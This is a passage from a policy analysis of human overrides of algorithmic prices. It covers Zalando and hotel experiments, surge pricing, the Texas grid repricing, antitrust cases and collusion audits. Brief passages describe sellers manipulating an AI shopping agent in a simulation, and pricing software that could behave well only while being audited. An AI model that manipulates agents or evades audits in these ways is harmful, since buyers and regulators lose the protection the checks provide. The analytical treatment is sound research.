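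The researchers tested the overrides by randomly blocking some of those that category managers proposed, without telling the managers. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of proposed overrides that Zalando forecast would be worst for profit. Blocking them raised prices by about 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but increased profit by 237 percent.

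The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. Among the products that managers had tried to override, prices rose by about 14 percent and revenue fell by 38 percent. Profit fell by 13 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better forecasts cut profit by 32 percent, while blocking the other half raised it by about 10 percent, though that increase was not statistically significant.

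### Why a costly override can help buyers

In the first experiment, customers paid much less because of the overrides and bought nearly three times as much. A company looking at that experiment would conclude that the overrides were mistakes.

Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €95 to supply. Thirty-five people buy it at the software's price of €130, and 100 buy it after a manager lowers the price to €100. The cost is invented, but the prices and quantities differ by the same percentages as in the first experiment. The override cuts profit from €1,225 to €500.

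The 35 people who would have bought the jacket anyway save €30 each, or €1,050 in total. The other 65 also gain, because the jacket is worth more to them than €100. If demand follows a straight line between the two prices, they gain €15 each on average, or €975 in total. Consumer surplus therefore rises by €2,025, and total surplus rises by €1,300. The override improves welfare by both measures, but the company has a strong incentive to stop it.

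The calculation probably overstates the buyers' gain. Some of the 65 would have bought a different jacket if this one had not been discounted. Zalando also has limited stock, so a jacket sold cheaply today is not available to someone else next month.

Lower prices on some products can also lead to higher prices on others. When the second experiment blocked all overrides, the average price across the whole assortment fell by 0.3 percent. Huelden's team believes the software made up for the missing discounts by lowering other prices. It maximises profit while meeting a revenue target, so it discounts less when managers' discounts bring in revenue. Buyers as a group may still have benefited from the overrides, since total unit sales fell by about 5 percent without them. But looking only at the products managers had discounted would overestimate the benefit.

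The better half of the overrides in the second experiment lowered prices and raised profit, so the company would allow them without a law. Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to block overrides that are likely to reduce profit. A company that did this would remove many discounts that helped its customers. It would also comply with a rule that only required human involvement in pricing, since managers could still propose prices.

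### What overrides teach the software

Overrides also change the software's later recommendations, so their timing matters. According to CRA, the consultancy where Maxime Cohen works, his team found that early overrides are valuable because they improve what the software learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. People and software together can earn more than either alone, but only if the person's judgement differs enough from the software's to add information and is not badly biased.

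The effect on buyers depends on what the software learns. A manager who often cuts prices gives the software evidence of how customers respond to low prices. If they respond strongly, a profit-maximising system will charge less in future, including on products she never checks, and buyers will benefit. If they respond weakly, it will learn that discounts lose money and may charge more.

### Hotels and the effort of changing a price

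Zalando's software sets the price unless a person acts. When software only recommends prices to a hotel, the old price stays until the manager changes it, so the effort of changing it matters. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine independent hotels that bought advice from the same vendor, using about 14 months of data with nearly 6 million daily observations of room prices and 60,000 bookings. The sample excludes hotels next to another of the vendor's clients, which makes collusion less of a concern.

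The recommended price for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. On most days the old price stayed in place. The hotels were mostly family businesses whose managers had other work to do. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in.

When managers did change a price, they usually copied the software's recommendation. Where the existing price had matched an earlier recommendation, about 84 percent of price changes matched the new one exactly. The figure rose to 95 percent when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent, although large changes might be expected to draw more scrutiny and more rejections. When managers chose their own price, they moved it in the same direction as the recommendation but less far, by about 7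 percent for a 10 percent change in the recommendation.

The researchers think this happens because managers expect the vendor to exaggerate to get their attention. Garcia's team estimates that the software exaggerated price changes by about 20 percent on average, and by 5 to 50 percent at individual hotels.

Suppose a festival raises the hotel's best price from $200 to $220. If the software exaggerates price changes by 20 percent, it recommends $224, and a manager who copies it charges guests $4 more than is best even for the hotel. If demand falls instead and the best price drops to $180, the software recommends $176, and guests pay $4 less than the best price. A manager who keeps the price at $200 charges guests $20 less than the best price during the festival and $20 more when the hotel is quiet.

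Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced the hotels' losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent. The team estimates that letting the software set every price would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36 percent, and that about 80 percent of the improvement would have come from more frequent price changes. These figures cover only the hotels' losses, and guests might have paid more or less under the software. It would have cut prices sooner in quiet seasons, but also raised them sooner for festivals.

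Workload also influences managers in other businesses. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied sales managers at a large fashion retailer who received recommended prices during clearance sales. According to Garcia and colleagues, the number of prices managers had to set was a main influence on whether they followed the recommendations.

### Shoppers who overrule an AI adviser

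Customers cannot usually change a seller's price, but they can reject the product that software recommends. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a shopping platform where an AI agent chooses for the buyer. Like real language models in earlier tests, the agent favours products near the top of a list and responds to badges and persuasive descriptions. Six sellers and the platform learn by trial and error how to make the most money. The platform learns to rank products largely by how much sellers pay, and the agent chooses weaker products more often.

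Affonso measures consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Surplus fell 37.1 percent, from 0.303 when the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions, to 0.191 after all the sellers had learned to exploit the agent.

In one version, shoppers sometimes ignored the agent and chose the highest-quality product themselves. The loss was 33.7 percent when they overrode 10 percent of recommendations, 29.7 percent when they overrode 20 percent, and still 15.1 percent when they overrode half.

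The loss of about 15 percent is relative to a fair market where half of shoppers also choose for themselves, which would give an average surplus of about 0.36. Compared with the fair market without overrides, shoppers do almost as well. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so a shopper who picks it gets a surplus of 0.41. If half of shoppers do so and the rest still get 0.191, the average is about 0.30, almost the same as in that market.

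However, shoppers who accept the agent's advice are about as badly off as before. Overruling an agent helps only the shopper who does it, unlike a seller's price override, which helps every later buyer. The simulation also makes overriding easy by assuming that shoppers can identify the best product, which is the task they delegated to the agent. Its sellers never change their prices, so it can't show whether rejecting bad recommendations would force prices down.

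### Who overrides, how often and in which direction

The table compares the four settings in which people could overrule individual prices or recommendations.

| Study | Who could override | How often | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* | Laboratory participants acting as sellers | 21–50% of the time when advised to charge 4, and 32–43% when advised to charge 1 | Down from 4 and up from 1, but more often down |
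| Huelden and colleagues | Category managers at Zalando | About 7% of daily prices | Down only, because the company allowed nothing else |
| Garcia and colleagues | Hotel managers | Usually kept the old price, and chose their own in about 16% of changes in the main sample | Towards smaller changes than the software recommended |
| Affonso | Simulated shoppers | 0–50% of choices, as set by the researcher | Towards the best product, by assumption |

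In the three studies of real people, those who could override the software worked for the seller or played the seller's role. How often they did so depended heavily on the effort involved. Laboratory participants with a single price to set overrode the software often, while busy hotel managers mostly left prices alone or copied the recommendation. The laboratory participants lowered the recommended price more often than they raised it, and Zalando's managers could only lower prices. The hotel managers tended to make smaller changes than the software recommended, which would favour guests when prices were rising and the hotel when they were falling.

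The size of the effect also depended on how the software responded. In the laboratory, one override could keep prices low for several periods because the software punished it. At Zalando, the software seems to have offset some of the managers' discounts by charging more for other products. The holiday-apartment formula, which counts overrides and measures how far each one moved the price, would have missed both effects.

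The field studies did not estimate consumer surplus or track how competing sellers responded. Zalando does not personalise its prices, and the hotels' managers set one base price per room and date, so there is no comparable evidence on overrides of personalised prices. No study let a customer or regulator replace a seller's price, or asked the person with the override to protect buyers.

No study compared a legally guaranteed override with one that an employer or vendor could withdraw. Zalando's method could answer part of that question. Researchers could let managers raise or lower prices, block a random share of the changes, and estimate what buyers gained or lost on every product, including those the managers did not try to reprice.

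## The argument against requiring a human override

Some critics of requiring a human override think automated prices mostly help buyers. Others accept that the prices can do harm, but doubt that a person with the power to replace them would undo the harm, or think a different law would do more.

### High prices can bring out supply

When there are too few drivers, a low fare leaves some people without a ride. Suppose 100 − *P* people want a ride at a fare of *P* dollars, and *P* − 10 drivers are willing to provide one. At $55, 45 people want a ride, 45 drivers are available, and consumer surplus is $1,012.50. If someone overrides the fare and sets it at $40, 60 people want a ride but only 30 drivers are available. If the cars are assigned at random, the 30 riders who get one gain an average of $30 each, or $900 in total, so riders as a group are worse off. They would be better off, with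 a total gain of $1,350, if the cars went to the 30 people who value them most, but a company that charges everyone $40 cannot tell who those people are.

Taylor (2025), in *The Case for Algorithmic Pricing*, extends the argument to quiet hours. If a ten-mile trip cost $25 all week, instead of $10 at quiet times and $40 at busy ones, trips that riders and drivers would have agreed to at $10 would not happen.

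*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement. Castillo, an economist, used Uber's own data to model riders, drivers and how the app matches them. He then simulated a market in which Uber chose the general level of fares but could not vary it with demand. The table shows how much better or worse off each group was with surge pricing than in that market.

| Group | Change, as a share of riders' total spending |
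|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% |
| Drivers | −0.98% |
| Uber (current profit) | −0.50% |
| Total | +2.15% |

Riders at every income level gained. The drivers who lost most were those who worked long hours, especially women.

Castillo's 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* covers about half a million trips in central Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. Uber rounded its surge multipliers, so two riders in almost identical conditions could see different fares, and Castillo used those differences to estimate how riders respond to price. Surge pricing shortened riders' waits and sent scarce cars to the people who would pay most for them. It also lowered the average fare, because without it Uber would have had to keep fares high all day to avoid running short of drivers at the busiest times.

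At the draft's average of roughly $12 a trip, the final figures work out to a gain of about 43 cents a trip for riders and losses of 12 cents for drivers and 6 cents for Uber. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The draft had put the riders' gain at 5.25 percent and the drivers' loss at 1.81 percent. It also assumed that, without surge pricing, Uber would choose the fare level best for riders.

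Evidence from a change of law in Nevada depends less on a model. Bibler and Tremblay (2026), in *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, compared ride receipts from Nevada with receipts from elsewhere in the United States, before and after the state abolished its cap on ride-hailing fares. Fares rose by 11 to 17 percent and trips by 13 to 16 percent. People normally buy less when a price goes up, so the extra trips suggest that the cap had been keeping drivers off the road. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that welfare rose by 12 to 19 percent, but riders who would have found a car anyway paid more.

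Findings differ on who gains from surge pricing and when. *Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services*, which uses data from China's largest ride-hailing platform, finds that surge pricing benefits drivers as well as riders but can hurt riders outside peak hours.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest contrary evidence, from Britain. It analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers who volunteered their records. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London and began varying the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Passengers paid more after the change. Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Uber's share was largest on the most expensive trips, and drivers earned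 less per minute on them.

That last finding weakens the supply argument, because a high fare brings out more drivers only if they receive the extra money. Binns and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes in the same years, such as growth in the number of drivers. Drivers with complaints may also have been more likely to volunteer for the study. Drivers spent more time waiting, which may have meant quicker pickups for passengers.

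Driverless taxis would weaken the supply argument further. Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* that the operator of such a fleet can send empty cars anywhere without offering drivers an incentive. High fares would then serve only to ration cars when the whole fleet is busy.

Overriding a surge fare is most likely to hurt riders where drivers receive the extra money and can respond to it. Even there, a right to replace a few extreme fares would leave most of the surge in place, whereas Castillo compares surge pricing with no surge pricing. A company can also lower the fare without lowering drivers' pay, as Uber did in Sydney in 2014.

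### People can override in the wrong direction

In February 2021, the Texas electricity regulator overrode a pricing formula and raised the wholesale price to the maximum its rules allowed, $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main power grid, uses the formula to raise prices as spare capacity shrinks. The Supreme Court of Texas recounts the events in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). A winter storm froze almost half of the state's generating equipment, and early on 15 February ERCOT began mandatory blackouts, which affected about 4 million customers, according to S&P Global. With power that scarce, the price should have been at the maximum, but it fell at times to about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed that the formula was treating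 those reserves as a sign that the blackouts had ended.

That evening, the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, ordered it to make prices reflect the blackouts. ERCOT entered a value in the formula by hand, which pushed the price to $9,000. The commission hoped the higher price would lead generators to add power and large industrial users to cut back.

The last blackout instruction ended at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, but ERCOT kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics (2021), which monitors the market for the commission, wrote that the order had required ERCOT to stop setting that price as soon as the blackouts ended. It estimated that the mistake overpriced energy by $16 billion over about 33 hours. If an electrically heated house used 0.1 megawatt-hours in that time, its power cost $900 at the wholesale price, compared with $120 at $1,200 per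 megawatt-hour.

Buyers as a whole lost much less than $16 billion, because many owned power plants or had already agreed on a price. Potomac Economics calculated that correcting the energy price would change what companies owed one another through ERCOT by about $3.2 billion. Generators had received another $1 billion for energy that they had not produced and nobody had needed. Some utilities went bankrupt, and all three commissioners resigned.

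The commission declined to recalculate the prices. Luminant, a power company that buys and sells electricity, said it had lost a net $1 billion and challenged the orders in court. In March 2023 an appeals court held that the commission had exceeded its powers, because state law prohibits it from setting prices. Liebmann and Pitts (2023), in *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals*, wrote that the ruling might force ERCOT to recalculate its bills for most hours of the storm. In June 2024 the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision and upheld the orders. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the ruling means that grid reliability must sometimes take priority over the goal of market-based prices, and that regulators may recalculate the storm's prices but need not. The case concerned the commission's power to issue the orders, not whether ERCOT held the price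 up for too long.

The episode is weaker evidence against human control than the $16 billion figure makes it seem, because the formula was already wrong before the override. A summary by the court's staff, *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, describes an algorithm that did not account for blackouts. The commission had a reason to replace the algorithm's price while the blackouts lasted. Its order may still have brought in little power, because a frozen power plant cannot respond to a higher price. Nobody had a similar reason after 17 February. If the formula had counted blackouts correctly, the override would have been unnecessary. Even with the faulty formula, an override that expired automatically when the blackouts ended would have avoided all of the monitor's $16 billion.

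People who set prices for sellers also raise them, usually with less publicity, as ZipRecruiter's managers did after their experiments. A law could protect only overrides that lower a price, so that it wouldn't help sellers charge more. But that right wouldn't let anyone raise a price so low that it causes a shortage, the problem the Texas commission thought it faced.

### Review does not scale

A person can also supervise a price without affecting it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking expected of them. He argues that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty software and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence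 that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

Green wrote about governments, whose decisions can take away someone's benefits or liberty. A pricing decision usually matters much less, but sellers make far more of them. MacKay and Weinstein, in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, cite an estimate that Amazon itself stocks 12 million products. At one minute per price, checking every product once a day would take 25,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

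Newer studies of pricing fit Green's first conclusion. When hotel managers changed a price, they mostly copied the software's recommendation, and managers at Zalando approved discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products. A law that required a person to approve every price would probably lead to more approvals of this kind. The seller could truthfully report that an employee had approved each price, even if she had approved them all with one click.

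This objection is strongest against mandatory approval. A right to override is useful even if nobody checks every price, because it protects a shop assistant who happens to notice a bad one. Reviewers could start with the highest prices, as the ZipRecruiter results suggest. To provide the evidence Green demands, a seller could add deliberately wrong prices to the review queue and count how many its reviewers stop.

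Mandatory approval also delays price cuts. Suppose that 100 − *P* people a week buy a product at a price of *P* dollars, and the software would lower the price from $60 to $50. Consumer surplus would rise from $800 to $1,250 a week, so a three-day wait for approval costs buyers about $193. Buyers gain nothing from the wait unless the reviewer finds a reason to cut the price further.

Delay can help buyers by slowing a rival's response to a price cut, which makes the cut worth making, but only if both sellers have to wait. A law could avoid delaying price cuts by requiring approval only for increases.

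### An override can protect the seller

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, forbids agreements between competitors. High prices alone do not violate it. People suing landlords or hotels that use the same software have to show that an agreement existed, even though the sellers may never have contacted one another. A seller that was free to reject the software's price can reply that it made its own decision.

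The hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* benefited from software licences that left each of them free to price its own rooms. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and other western states, became the first federal appeals court to rule on algorithmic pricing, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq. The plaintiffs argued that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had broken the law by licensing the same pricing software. The court affirmed the dismissal of their claims. It held that competitors do not break the law merely by independently choosing the same vendor, without agreeing with one another to do so or to follow its recommendations. The court added that the software could raise concerns if the hotels agreed to follow its prices, or if it pooled and shared their confidential data.

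Trial courts have reached different results in similar cases.

| Case | Year | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage litigation, Tennessee | 2023 | Claims went ahead under the rule of reason | No direct agreement between competitors, and no complete delegation of pricing to the software |
| *Duffy v. Yardi*, Washington State | 2024 | Claims went ahead as price fixing that is illegal in itself | Competitors allegedly shared non-public information through the same software provider |
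| *Segal v. Amadeus IT Group*, Illinois | 2026 | Claims dismissed | No alleged agreement to coordinate prices, only sharing of combined, anonymous information |

The difference between the first two results matters a good deal to a defendant. If price fixing is illegal in itself, the plaintiffs need not prove that it harmed competition. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the harm against any benefits, which makes a case longer and harder for plaintiffs to win. In the Tennessee case, the court applied the rule of reason partly because the landlords kept some control over their rents. A law that guaranteed every seller an override would let every defendant make the same argument.

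The Justice Department and the FTC reject that argument. In a March 2024 court statement, they wrote that an agreement to use shared prices is "still unlawful even when co-conspirators retain some pricing discretion". Abbott (2025), in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, quotes the passage to criticise it. The agencies reason that competitors who fix a starting price can raise what customers pay even if they later depart from it. Suppose two hotels would each charge $150 a night if they competed, and the same software recommends $200 to both. If each manager overrides it every night and takes 10 percent off, guests still pay $180, which is $30 more than under competition.

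Abbott replies that this view will discourage companies from using software that merely helps them respond to the market. He draws on the economist Jay Ezrielev, who argues that price fixing requires a way to make participants keep to the fixed price, and that the courts in the RealPage and *Duffy* cases did not identify one. By this reasoning, the freedom to override is evidence that no cartel exists, because a member could cheat whenever it liked. This argument is more convincing for hotels with empty rooms than for nearly full apartment buildings.

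The two sides disagree most about what counts as an agreement. The agencies argue that a vendor can invite competitors to act together, and that competitors can accept by signing up, even if they never deal with one another directly. The Justice Department made these arguments to the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson*, but the hotels won. A Justice Department official has since said that companies could face criminal charges if they knowingly agree to use software that relies on their non-public data to set prices, although the department has not yet brought such a case. That test concerns the agreement to share data for setting competitors' prices, so an unused override would be a weak defence.

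A right to override need not protect sellers from liability, because the law that creates it could state that having the power to reject a price is no defence to a claim of price fixing. New York has already gone further for rents. Abbott reports that a landlord there can be liable without having directly adopted the software's recommendation.

### Other remedies reach the cause

An override changes a price after the software has set it. MacKay and Weinstein would instead change the conditions that make the price high. They are concerned with sellers whose faster software raises prices across a market without collusion, a practice antitrust law does not cover.

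Their main proposal is to make all sellers in a market set prices at the same time, perhaps daily or weekly. In the earlier example of a fast and a slow seller, the slow one kept its price at $60 because the fast one would soon undercut anything lower. If both had to set their prices for the week at once, a cut to $59.99 would win every customer and earn about $1,600, twice what the seller earns by staying at $60. The fast seller knows this too, so neither can rely on the other to stay at $60.

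A regulator could enforce such a rule by watching when prices change, without inspecting sellers' software. The main drawback is that sellers could not react to unexpected changes in demand or supply. MacKay and Weinstein suggest that ride-hailing companies could publish fares that vary every half hour, as long as they fix the schedule a day or a week ahead. Fares could then rise at rush hour, but not in response to a train breakdown.

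Two governments have tried something similar by restricting when petrol stations can change their prices. Since 2009 Austria has let stations raise prices only once a day, and since 2011 only at noon, but they can cut prices at any time. Western Australia makes stations report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Both governments publish the prices online. The rules were meant to help drivers compare prices, and neither targeted pricing software.

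Two laboratory studies predicted that Austria's rule would raise prices, but a study of actual prices found that they fell. The same study found no significant change in Western Australia, while later research by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations' profit margins there rose substantially. One possible reason is that published, fixed prices make it easier for competitors to follow one another. A rule like Austria's could also make a station hesitate to cut its price at 1 p.m., because the station could not raise it again until noon the next day.

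MacKay and Weinstein also consider banning software from using rivals' prices. This would stop the fast seller from threatening to undercut the slow one automatically. They concede that sellers also use rivals' prices to compete, so the ban could raise or lower prices.

Limits on shared data address the harm that a common vendor can cause. The judgment against RealPage bars its software from using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents, though RealPage may still train its models on such data once it is at least 12 months old. This remedy works even if property managers never notice that a rent is inflated. Abbott objects that the remedy will make the software less accurate, and Ezrielev warns that companies might respond by publishing their data, which would make collusion easier.

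Other rules change how much a company earns from a high price. In a simulation of driverless taxis in Manhattan, Kügler and colleagues charged the operator a penalty for fares too far above their historical level. The share of travellers who faced excessive fares fell from 22 to 1 percent, and the operator paid almost nothing in penalties because it learned to avoid them. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that limiting platforms' commission to 15 percent in Nevada would have raised welfare by 31 percent compared with the old cap on fares, a larger gain than the state got from abolishing the cap.

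When harmful prices follow a pattern, these remedies are usually better than an override. They apply to every sale, including those that nobody reviews, and they bind all sellers. State bans on personalised pricing work the same way.

An override is most useful when a price is wrong for a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Limiting how often prices change would not have stopped Uber's fares from rising during an attack, and fixing fares a day ahead might have kept drivers at home. An override also helps when firms share a pricing vendor, because a firm must be able to reject the vendor's price to compete on its own. In laboratory experiments, overriding a collusive algorithm lowered prices. An override that expires can also limit the damage while a regulator works out a general rule.

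The remedies can also interfere with each other. A seller in Western Australia who posts a price of $20 a litre by mistake would have to leave it in place until 6 a.m. the next day if the rule made no exception for errors. A seller in Austria could correct it at once, because the rule there restricts only increases.

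## Deciding when a price should be overridden

A right to override harmful prices is usable only if someone can identify those prices. Consumer surplus cannot be measured directly, because nobody observes the most each buyer would have paid. The trigger for an override therefore has to be something a person or program can check while the price still applies.

Most triggers combine a benchmark price with a threshold for how far the software's price may exceed it. An audit instead examines how the software behaves over many prices.

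| Trigger | Data needed | Speed | Typical errors | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise over a past price | The seller's own price history | Immediate | Flags increases caused by higher costs, and misses prices that were already too high | Raise the price early, or in small steps |
| Margin over cost | An up-to-date unit cost | Immediate once costs are on file | Flags products with high fixed costs and low unit costs | Overstate costs |
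| Comparison between buyers | What others pay for the same thing at the same time | Immediate for the seller, slow for outsiders | Flags harmless price tests, and misses a high price that everyone pays | Withdraw discounts, or sell slightly different versions |
| Audit of the software | A long log of prices and sales, or access to the software | Slow | Misses collusion that resembles high costs | Price as if costs were higher |

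### A rise over a past price

Price-gouging laws use this trigger. In California, once officials declare an emergency, sellers may not raise the prices of many goods and services by more than 10 percent, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. Sellers who start offering a product after the declaration have no earlier price to compare, so the law caps their price at 50 percent above cost. Los Angeles County says a separate county code applies the same 10 percent limit to rents. These limits were in place before both houses passed a bill to amend the state law on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1365* (2026).

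The state law also allows for rising costs. According to National Law Review, a seller may charge a higher price if it is no more than 10 percent above the seller's costs plus the usual markup. Suppose a shop bought a case of water for $12 and sold it for $20 before a wildfire. If its costs stay the same, its limit is $22. If the wholesale price rises to $18, the shop may add its usual $8 markup and then 10 percent, and charge up to $28.60. A new seller who pays the same $18 may charge up to $27.

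A program can apply the basic cap with one stored number per product, but with dynamic pricing that number may not exist. If a ride cost $15 at noon and $40 at rush hour on the day before the emergency, the law must specify which fare or average to use.

Choosing the date of the past price to compare against is harder outside emergencies. A trigger that compares each price with the previous day's lets software raise a price by 9 percent a day, nearly doubling it in eight days, without exceeding a 10 percent limit. California avoids this by comparing prices with those before the emergency declaration, but the comparison becomes less meaningful as costs and demand change.

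A percentage cap is also better at catching sudden increases than small, lasting ones. Margins at some German petrol stations rose 28 percent after both local competitors adopted pricing software. If the margin is a tenth of the pump price, that increase raises the price by only 2.8 percent, which a 10 percent cap would miss.

### A margin over cost

A cost-based trigger depends on knowing what one more unit costs to supply, which is unusually easy to work out for power plants. ISO New England runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market in six US states. Its *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) gives a formula that adds the cost of fuel, emissions permits and variable maintenance to any later profit the plant gives up by running now. If a plant burns 8 units of gas per megawatt-hour at $5 each, spends $6 per megawatt-hour on permits and $4 on maintenance,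 and gives up no later profit, one more megawatt-hour costs $50 to supply.

For a service like ZipRecruiter's, with a unit cost near zero, the formula would also have to include a share of the fixed costs. That share depends on how many units the seller expects to sell, which depends on the price.

Sellers also know their costs better than anyone checking them. ISO New England requires owners to document their costs, to use current market prices where possible instead of what they paid for old stock, and in some cases to disclose that their supplier is an affiliated company. Without a similar disclosure rule, a retailer that buys from its own subsidiary could pass a cost-based test by paying the subsidiary a higher price.

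### A comparison between buyers

For personalised prices, the trigger can compare each quote with what other buyers pay. Among the 40 buyers whom software charged $90, $55 or $25, the median price is $55, so a trigger set at 50 percent above the median would flag anything over $82.50. It would flag only the $90 price, which ten of the buyers paid.

The choice of benchmark matters because sellers will adjust their offers to it. If the law used the lowest price instead, the $25 offer would limit every other price to $37.50. The seller would earn more by withdrawing that offer, which would raise the lowest price to $55 and the limit to $82.50. Ten people would then go without the product. With the median as the benchmark, the $25 offer does not reduce what the seller may charge anyone else.

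Comparing prices requires a rule for what counts as the same product at the same time. An airline could attach a slightly different baggage allowance to each fare so that no two are identical, and two fares an hour apart may differ because seats have sold. A seller can check its own records immediately, but outsiders have to recruit shoppers, as Groundwork did for its Instacart study.

This trigger cannot catch software that raises everyone's price, as colluding programs do, so a law aimed at collusion would need another one.

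### An audit of the software

Several economists and computer scientists propose checking the software instead of its individual prices. One option is to read the source code, but Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) object in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that this requires expensive expert work, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. They also doubt tests on simulated markets, which cover only a fraction of the situations the software will encounter. A seller could also design software to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

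"Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion" (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes using the pricing software's sales records to measure its calibrated regret. For each price the software charged, an auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price on the same occasions. A competing seller would gain little because it already charges the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, whereas a colluding seller could earn more immediately by cutting its price.

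Suppose a product costs $6 to supply, and when the software charged $12, the seller sold 40 units a day for a profit of $240. The records suggest that at $10 it would have sold 70 units a day for a profit of $280. The seller's regret, meaning the profit it missed by charging $12, is $40 a day, which is evidence against the seller.

To estimate how much the seller would have sold at $10, the auditor needs the software's prices to vary somewhat. The 2024 proposal required the software to have some chance of charging every possible price in each period, so an honest seller that never charges $3.00 instead of $2.99 would fail. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. For prices the seller hardly ever tries, its audit assumes the sales that fit the data and make the seller's regret highest. The seller passes if its regret is still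 low.

The auditor rarely knows the exact unit cost, so a seller also passes if any cost within an accepted range would explain its prices. In the example, cutting the price to $10 stops being profitable once the unit cost reaches $7.33, so an auditor who accepts costs of up to $8 would pass the seller. The same weakness appeared in tests on simulated Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices. The audit caught them when the cost range was narrow and accurate, but not when it extended far above the true cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang, who ran the tests, suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, but this brings back the main difficulty of a cost-based trigger.

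*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 survey, supports the general approach, arguing that regulation should rely on observable data rather than source code.

The newest proposal, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), needs neither sales records nor cost data. It assumes that an auditor can pause each program's learning and find out what it would charge after any combination of past prices. The auditor then maps where prices would go from each combination.

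A reviewer deciding whether to override a price can look for the punishment pattern of the collusive algorithm from the laboratory experiment in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Two sellers with six possible prices each can charge 36 combinations. From 34 of them, two copies of the algorithm would both drop to 1 as punishment before returning to the high price of 4. Two competitive programs would typically go straight to the low price from any combination.

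Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured such bottlenecks in 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs. Three of their measures, including the size of the largest bottleneck, had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value with how close the programs' profits came to the monopoly level. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation, so these measures could help an auditor choose which programs to investigate but would be weak grounds for replacing a price. The method also misses programs that punish a price cut forever, because their maps appear to lead to a competitive price. The programs tested remembered only one period, and a language-model agent that bases its price on a hundred periods of history and its own notes would be much harder to map.

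Retaliation is not always evidence of collusion, because competing sellers also respond to a price cut with a cut of their own (Dorner, 2021, *Algorithmic collusion*). A cut so deep that the retaliating seller loses money in the short term is stronger evidence, since it makes sense only as part of a longer plan.

Auditors may also need to examine sellers together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests of one seller at a time can miss coordination. It also shows that honest bidders already behave so alike that a test comparing them needs a high threshold for raising an alarm. Checking what information the pricing software uses may be simpler. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion depends strongly on this information when sellers change their prices at different times.

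All these audits evaluate a program or a period of pricing rather than individual prices. They can justify changing the software, but they are too slow to protect someone about to buy.

### How electricity markets do it

US electricity markets already replace suspect prices while the market is running. Power plant owners offer electricity at a stated price. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts generally sets the price for everyone at that location. An owner of several plants may therefore gain by asking a very high price at one of them.

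ISO New England compares each offer with the plant's reference level, an estimate of what the plant would ask under competition. In its real-time market, the general test has four steps:

1. The operator checks whether the owner is pivotal, meaning that the market could not meet demand without its plants. If all plants together offer 20,000 megawatts and the region needs 19,000, including reserves, an owner with 1,500 megawatts is pivotal and one with 800 is not.
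2. The conduct test compares a pivotal owner's offers with their reference levels. An offer fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300 percent or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. The plant with a $50 reference level fails if it asks for more than $150. Offers below $25 are exempt.
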